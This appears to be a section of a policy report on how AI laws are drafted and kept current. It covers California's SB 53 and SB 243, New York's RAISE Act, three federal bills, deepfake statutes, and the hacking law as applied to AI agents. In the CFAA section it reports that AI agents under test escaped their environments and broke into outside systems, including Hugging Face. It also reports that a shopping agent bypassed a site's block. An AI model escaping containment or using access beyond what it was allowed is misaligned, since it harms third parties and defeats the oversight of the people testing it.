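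Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about unreliable probabilities is therefore serious, but it doesn't settle the matter in favour of waiting, because nobody can show that the chance is below 0.5% either. Legislators can get round part of the problem by writing laws that cost less when misdirected. If a law that would prevent the same damage cost only $100 million when misdirected, the break-even chance would be about 0.01%, and many people who disagree about the risk could still agree on the law. However, cheaper laws may also prevent less damage.

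### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is close to this low-burden kind of law. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The largest developers, with yearly revenue above $500 million, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report safety concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

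SB 53 depends on a forecast that the worst dangers will come from the models trained with the most computation. That assumption is already weaker because developers also use other ways to improve models. The act also defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control.

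The incidents of 2026 don't fit those definitions neatly. As signed, the act makes a loss of control reportable if it causes death or injury. If a model under test hacked another company and hurt nobody, its developer would probably have to report the break-in only if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An incident-reporting law ought to collect early warnings like this, but the break-in might go unreported.

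SB 53 has provisions for keeping it up to date. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend changes to the main definitions every year, and the emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the reports it receives. However, only the legislature can change the definitions, and the act has no expiry date. Since the act mainly requires companies to write down and publish what they do, a mistaken forecast does little harm. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that how California carries out the law will also affect AI governance elsewhere.

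The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's SB 53, and it now relies on much the same forecast. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will publish yearly reports. New York gave up a power to stop dangerous releases, which would have mattered most if the severe forecasts are right, in return for a law that does less damage if they are wrong.

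### The three bills in Congress

Three federal bills, none of which is law, would restore that power at the national level. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | What it would add | Main forecast behind it | What it provides for being wrong |
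|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Outside verification, but no binding federal safety standards | Outside verifiers will be able to recognise a dangerous model | Few fixed rules to become outdated |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Tests before release will reveal the danger | The government decides model by model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, liability and limits on the pace of development | AI may improve too fast for people to oversee it | The regulator sets the standards, and liability does not depend on how the harm happens |

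The revised FRONTIER Act, led by the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, makes the fewest guesses about the technology. Its weak point is the assumption that outside verifiers will be able to measure the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed an earlier proposal for a federal framework and found that the proposal's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits relied on methods that "do not yet exist". The FRONTIER Act has the same problem until somebody develops those methods. In the meantime, a confident certificate from a verifier who can't measure the danger could be worse than no certificate.

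Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further because it would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. This makes p depend on whether tests can find a danger in advance. The bill also focuses on release, while some of the incidents that alarmed Congress involved unreleased models. A mistake would do more harm than under the FRONTIER Act, since refusing or delaying a harmless model deprives every user of it. Licensed companies and their verifiers would also have reason to defend the system later, which raises R. But Hashim and colleagues note that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If Congress waits, companies will still need government approval, but without the limits that a statute could set.

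The SAFE AI Act comes from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Its most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, enforce limits on how fast companies' models gain abilities. The center could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The provision rests on the forecast that AI systems will soon do much of the work of building their successors, which is more specific than any forecast behind the other bills. If they don't, the power might go unused and do little harm, or officials might use it to slow useful work.

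Other parts of the draft depend less on getting the details right. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a bank could sue whether a model had emptied its accounts or wiped its records. Rep. Sara Jacobs described the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's announcement of the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That is plausible for standards that a regulator can rewrite, though somebody would still have to notice that they were outdated.

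Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if it were enacted in March 2027, companies would have until September 2028 to comply. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. The delay is reasonable in that the regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards. The EU had to postpone its own rules for high-risk AI when the standards were late. But by Fagan and Khan's reasoning, a distant date also gives companies less reason to prepare now.

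The sponsors respond by dividing the bill by urgency. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous AI model almost immediately. This follows from the theoretical model, since an emergency power covers harm that can't be undone and imposes no compliance costs until someone uses it. But a Secretary could also use it against a company that is merely out of favour. The sponsors promise due process, and how quickly a company could challenge an order in court will matter more than any of the technical definitions.

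### A first law that blocks a second

All these calculations assume that a legislature can later correct an early law, but an early law may prevent a better one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made this complaint about a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act of July, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation while the risks grew. Congress has seldom amended Section 230 since 1996, which gives the worry some support. But the EU added rules and postponed others within two years of its AI Act entering into force.

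Federal preemption makes the problem worse, because it stops states from filling the gaps that Congress leaves. In June 2026 Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but that the override would make it do more harm than good. The three-year limit would have reduced the damage, but three years is a long time in AI, and the override would have applied even if the federal rules proved useless.

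The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan took from that draft, still aimed at uniform national standards. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. By December none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws, and Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the revised version. States could therefore correct a federal mistake without waiting for Congress. The drawback is the patchwork that Obernolte wanted to avoid, since a developer might have to satisfy federal evaluators, California's emergency office and New York's financial regulator about the same model.

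## How to word a law against a harm that may change form

Legislators can word a law so that it is more likely to cover a harm that changes form, and the laws described so far give some evidence about which wording lasts.

### The laws side by side

| Law | What legislators predicted | What the definition turned on | What arrived | What became of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah Digital Signature Act, 1995 | Strangers would sign online contracts with certified keys | Tool: one kind of encryption | Card payments, and certificates for websites | Hardly used, repealed in 2006 |
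| Communications Decency Act, 1996 | Children would stumble on pornography | Victim's age, and "indecent" content | Pornography on teenagers' phones | Ban struck down in 1997 |
| Section 230, 1996 | Fear of lawsuits would stop services removing posts | What the service does | Social networks, online marketplaces | In force |
| Child Pornography Prevention Act, clause B, 1996 | Computer images would pass for photographs | Effect: the image appears to show a minor | The predicted images, but only after 2022 | Partly struck down in 2002, narrowed in 2003 |
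| The same act, clause C | People would alter pictures of real children | Victim: an identifiable minor | Sexual fakes of real children, made with apps | In force |
| Child Online Protection Act, 1998 | Children would find pornography on the Web | Actor: commercial websites | Pornography on teenagers' phones | Never enforced |
| Texas SB 751, 2019 | A fake video would ruin a candidate days before the vote | Medium and time window: video, 30 days | Cloned voices, altered photographs, open campaign ads | In force, no known conviction |
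| California AB 730, 2019 | The same | Victim and time window: a candidate, 60 days | The same | In force, no known lawsuit |
| California AB 602, 2019 | Fake sex films of performers | Actor and medium: people who disclose an "audiovisual work" | Fake nude photographs of classmates | Extended in 2025 |
| California AB 2839, 2024 | Fakes would mislead voters | Effect: likely harm to a candidate or to trust in the result | Parodies | Blocked for the people who sued |
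| Montana SB 25, 2025 | The same | Tool and message: AI content in negative ads | Altered photographs on flyers | Blocked for the people who sued |
| EU AI Act, 2021 draft | Harm from AI built for one risky job | Purpose | ChatGPT | Rewritten before adoption |

Most of these forecasts were roughly right about what the technology would be able to do. Computer images can now be mistaken for photographs, and almost anyone can make a fake video of a senator. Legislators more often misjudged who would do it and how. They expected anonymous people to deceive voters, but the deceivers were campaign consultants who put their names to their work. Teenagers made sexual fakes of girls in their class, while legislators had expected fakes of film stars.

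Three of the laws that failed in court required people to predict a stranger's reaction. Under the Communications Decency Act, a speaker had to guess what the most easily offended community would think. Clause B depended on whether a viewer would think the picture showed a minor, and AB 2839 on whether a clip was likely to harm a candidate. Clause C depends on whether the picture shows a particular child, which a prosecutor can check.

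The 2019 election laws were narrow enough to avoid trouble, but they have had little effect. Defining the subject by its function worked for Section 230 but not for the EU's 2021 draft, which was written as if each AI product had only one function.

Twelve laws are too few to prove a rule, and wording was not the only thing that determined whether they survived. Utah's act did not restrict speech, so it never came before the courts that struck down other laws. AB 730 may have survived only because nobody has challenged it.

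### One offence, drafted three ways

A legislature can test its wording on real events before it votes. The table gives three invented drafts of a deepfake offence.

| Draft | Wording |
|---|---|
| Tool | No one may publish a realistic image, recording or video of a real person that artificial intelligence has created or altered, unless that person consents. |
| Video | No one may publish, in the 30 days before an election, a video that falsely shows a candidate saying or doing something, with intent to influence the result. |
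| Injury | No one may publish a realistic false depiction of an identifiable person, however made, without that person's consent, knowing that it is likely to do that person serious harm, if it does so. |

The next table applies them to six events from earlier sections. It counts the parody and the flyer as wrongly caught by any draft that covers them, because judges have protected the people who published them.

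| Event | Tool draft | Video draft | Injury draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone call in a cloned Biden voice, 2024 | Caught | Missed: sound only | Missed: the voters were the victims |
| Kohls's labelled parody of Kamala Harris, 2024 | Wrongly caught | Rightly missed, but only because he posted it in July | Rightly missed, unless Harris could prove serious harm |
| The Montana flyer with the added pride flag, 2026 | Wrongly caught if the software used AI | Rightly missed: a photograph | Possibly wrongly caught |
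| A fake nude of a classmate | Caught | Missed: she is not a candidate | Caught |
| A chatbot that argues voters out of their views | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A politician who calls real footage fake | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The video draft, which resembles the Texas law, covers none of the six. It would have covered the fake news bulletin that falsely showed the Irish candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, which is the kind of event legislators had predicted.

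The tool draft covers the most events, but the list favors it because nearly all six involved AI. The draft would not cover the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi, which is not on the list. It also covers a great deal that nobody wants to forbid. Phone cameras now use AI to sharpen faces, so someone who posts a snapshot of a friend without asking could be committing a crime. The draft would become broader every year as AI spread into ordinary software, although people usually expect a law that names a tool to become too narrow.

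The injury draft covers a classmate's nude image whether the boy made it with an app or a pair of scissors. It is harder to apply to the flyer, because a judge would have to decide whether appearing beside a pride flag does a candidate "serious harm", and some voters would think better of the candidate for it. The draft might also fail to protect the classmate, since the boy could deny knowing that the picture would hurt her, much as he could deny malice under Virginia's 2019 law.

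No single draft handles the phone call, the nude and the parody correctly, because they have little in common except the software. The call misled voters, the nude humiliated a girl, and the parody mocked a politician. A legislature would do better to write one offence for sexual images, with no need to prove injury, and another for deceiving people about voting. It could leave mockery to defamation law. These offences would not cover the chatbot or the politician's denial, but the case for forbidding either of those is weak.

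All three drafts were written with hindsight, so the test only shows how they apply to past events. Legislators can make the test harder by asking a bill's opponents to supply some of the events, including lawful ones.

### The argument over technology-neutral wording

The injury draft is technology-neutral, which lawyers usually recommend to stop a law from ageing. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, thinks such wording can help but cannot make a law future-proof. Her example is a rule that every car must have anti-lock brakes. A neutral version would require every car to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road, whatever brakes it has.

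Suppose a company then builds a car that has poor brakes but bounces harmlessly off anything it hits. The car would protect people just as well, but it would break the rule. A legislature could avoid this by setting a more general goal, but no engineer could design a car from the most general one, that everyone must act to preserve human life. Bennett Moses therefore advises drafters to choose the most general goal at which the law still works in practice.

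She also suggests looking for words that stand in for a broader idea, as "document" may stand for any preserved communication. The drafter can write out the broader idea, or define a general term and add a non-exhaustive list of examples. If the Texas drafters had asked what "video" stood for, they might have written "any recording or picture", and the law could have covered the faked photographs of Dade Phelan. But drafters can't foresee every change. A legislator in 1800 could not have known that "mother" would become ambiguous once one woman could carry another's genetic child.

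In Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010), the legal scholar Paul Ohm argued against technology-neutral wording in government surveillance laws. He mainly objects that a neutral law expands to cover technologies the legislature never examined and "loses its tether to the evidence Congress considered". In 1994 Congress required telecommunications carriers to build networks that the police could wiretap, after hearings that dealt almost entirely with digital telephone switches. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission, at the Justice Department's request, extended the duty to broadband and internet calls, despite objections from libraries and universities.

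A law that names a technology stops applying when people move to another one. Ohm calls this a "technology sunset" and prefers it to an expiry date because it takes effect when circumstances change, not on an arbitrary day. The government then has to go back to Congress and explain why it needs new powers.

He accepts that this works only if some general rule applies after the specific one has lapsed. For American surveillance, that rule is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. He even thinks it helps that the rule is unclear, because a government lawyer who is unsure what the courts will allow tends to hold agents back.

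This argument is convincing for surveillance but harder to apply to laws that bind citizens. An intelligence agency whose powers have lapsed has lawyers and a strong reason to ask for new powers, while a schoolgirl whose case falls outside an old statute does not. A vague law that makes wiretappers hesitate protects other people's privacy, but one that makes satirists hesitate only reduces what they publish. The need for a good general rule in the background still applies, as does the warning about evidence. A defamed candidate has such a rule to fall back on, so a narrow election law can lapse without much harm, but victims of sexual fakes had much less to rely on in 2019.

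The two scholars also disagree about who should keep a law up to date. Bennett Moses would give the job to expert agencies, which can change their rules faster than a legislature can. Ohm distrusts agencies in his field because they hear only one side of the argument between security and privacy and have repeatedly widened their own powers. Both can be right, because an agency that conducts surveillance gains power whenever it reads the law broadly, while one that sets braking distances gains little from setting them badly.

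Wording that is neutral about technology can also hide an assumption about something else. The Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", but in 2025 a federal appeals court held that the author must be human. Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, used copyright law to argue that neutral drafting is often self-defeating, and according to an article in Lawfare, courts have struggled to apply the 1976 wording to AI.

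### California's bot law and companion chatbots

California's bot-disclosure law, SB 1001, shows how a law can cover the right technology but target the wrong harm. Legislators passed it in 2018, when people were worried about automated social media accounts that posed as ordinary citizens, especially after the 2016 presidential election. The law forbids using a bot to deceive someone in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

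SB 1001 defines a bot as an "automated online account" whose posts or actions all or nearly all come from software. This fits a fake voter on a social network but is an awkward description of a companion chatbot, an app that plays a friend or lover and remembers the user from day to day. The law's idea of harm fits even less well, because people who use these apps generally know they are talking to software, and many use them for that reason. Parents who have sued chatbot companies over a child's suicide complain about what the chatbot said and how dependent their child became on it, and disclosing that it was a bot would not have addressed either complaint.

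The law also does not cover the persuasive chatbot in the drafting test, because its users knew it was a bot but did not know its purpose.

California passed a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025. It applies to AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with exceptions for customer service, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. Companies must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, including referring users to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must take measures against sexual images and remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

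The new definition describes what the product does for the user, so it should still apply if the product changes from text to voice or to a robot. But it is unclear whether it covers general assistants. Some people treat ChatGPT as a friend, and it is capable of meeting their social needs, even though OpenAI also sells it for writing spreadsheets.

SB 243 may still be fitted too closely to the cases that prompted it. Its most specific duties concern suicide, so a chatbot that encouraged a user to stop eating, or to believe that relatives were spies, could do serious damage without triggering them. SB 243 also keeps the old law's remedy by requiring regular reminders that the chatbot is artificial. Most users already know this, though the reminders may do some good by interrupting a long conversation.

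### The 1986 hacking law and AI agents

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has the opposite problem, because it easily covers new machines but may not cover the AI systems that now operate them. Ohm notes that its definition of a computer lists several types of device but is meant to cover all types, and that one appeals court has applied it to mobile phones and iPods. The act describes the offender as "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. In 1986, "whoever" could hardly have meant anything but a person or an organisation run by people.

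In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop for users. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, and Perplexity had bypassed Amazon's block. In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order on 4 August.

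The judges reasoned that the agent was "a tool, not a person". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that they took "access" to mean entering the computer system itself, and found that the user had done this with the agent's help. Perplexity's own servers never contacted Amazon's directly. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) notes that the court also relied on the rule that judges should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, an ordinary customer who used an agent might have committed a crime.

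Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) stresses that the ruling is narrow. The ruling concerns only the word "access" and how Perplexity's agent dealt with Amazon, and it leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the ruling stayed in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

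It was easy to find a person behind the shopping agent, because a customer had told it what to buy. It is harder to find one behind the break-ins of July 2026. *Ninth Circuit* (Masnick, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests, partly because a configuration error had left them connected to the internet when they had been told that everything around them was simulated. Lawyers mostly doubt that either company broke the 1986 act, because it requires intentional access and no human decided to break in.

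Masnick compares these cases with that of Robert Morris, who in 1988 released a program that spread by itself and disabled much of the early internet. A court convicted Morris under the same act. Morris deliberately released a program designed to enter other people's computers, whereas the AI companies gave their agents a task and the agents found the way in.

The 1986 act may therefore miss conduct very close to what Congress feared, which was an intruder breaking into a computer system and taking data. John Hinderaker, one of the judges in the Amazon case, said at the hearing that the act was "not really built" to consider AI, and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent (Stockopedia).

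Defining "whoever" to include software would not solve this, since nobody can fine or imprison a program. Congress could instead make companies liable for what their agents do, regardless of intent, as the draft SAFE AI Act would. It would then have to decide whether to apply the same rule to Perplexity, whose agent bought things that customers had asked for. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look at how much the provider does for its users. He warns that the line is undefined, which would lead to inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits.

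### Ways to update a law

Some of a law's wording will go out of date, however well legislators choose it. Several devices let officials change part of a law without another vote, and each can fail in a different way.

A legislature can state a goal and leave the definitions to an agency. In Bennett Moses's example, the statute would authorise an agency to make rules for the safe design of vehicles, and the agency could rewrite its braking test when the bouncing car appeared. She also relied on a doctrine under which American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so Congress now has to grant such a power more clearly. The main danger is that the agency extends the law in ways the legislature never considered, as happened with the wiretapping duty. An agency may also never use its power.

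The EU often puts lists in annexes, which the European Commission can amend. Schrepel notes that the Commission may use this power only for the "non-essential" parts of a law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can add high-risk uses, but only in areas the annex already names, such as hiring and education. This works while new products resemble the old ones, but general-purpose models did not.

Officials can also move a threshold, such as the AI Act's 10²⁵ operations, but this doesn't correct a poor choice of what to count. A fixed number can also change which cases a law covers. A company suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act must show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, according to Cooley. Inflation makes that threshold easier to meet over time, so more disputes qualify without anyone having decided that they should.

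A standby power, such as the one behind the UK's register of encryption providers, places no burden on anyone until a minister uses it, but it can lapse before the harm arrives. It also depends on a forecast. The British government could have opened the register, but could not have turned it into a different scheme if the harm had come from somewhere else. If Congress words the power more broadly to avoid this, as in the SAFE AI Act's emergency orders, officials have more room to misuse it.

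Reporting duties are meant to reveal harms that legislators failed to predict, but legislators choose what must be reported based on the harms they did predict. From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires chatbot companies to tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports won't cover users who became isolated or delusional. Similarly, the state's SB 53 doesn't require companies to report break-ins that hurt nobody. A duty to report anything the company investigated as serious would catch more unexpected harms, but it would also give companies a reason to investigate less.

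Companies may also comply only on paper. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes a US government programme for sharing information about cyber threats. Many companies joined, but a 2020 inspection found that few had shared anything useful. They had reason to fear that sharing would lead to punishment or embarrassment. Aviation has done better with a voluntary system in which airlines and manufacturers send incident reports to Mitre, a non-profit research organisation, which circulates them anonymously. This protects the companies from competitors and regulators, so they have less reason to hold back. The drawback for AI is that someone harmed by an unsafe model could not use the reports to find out which company to sue.
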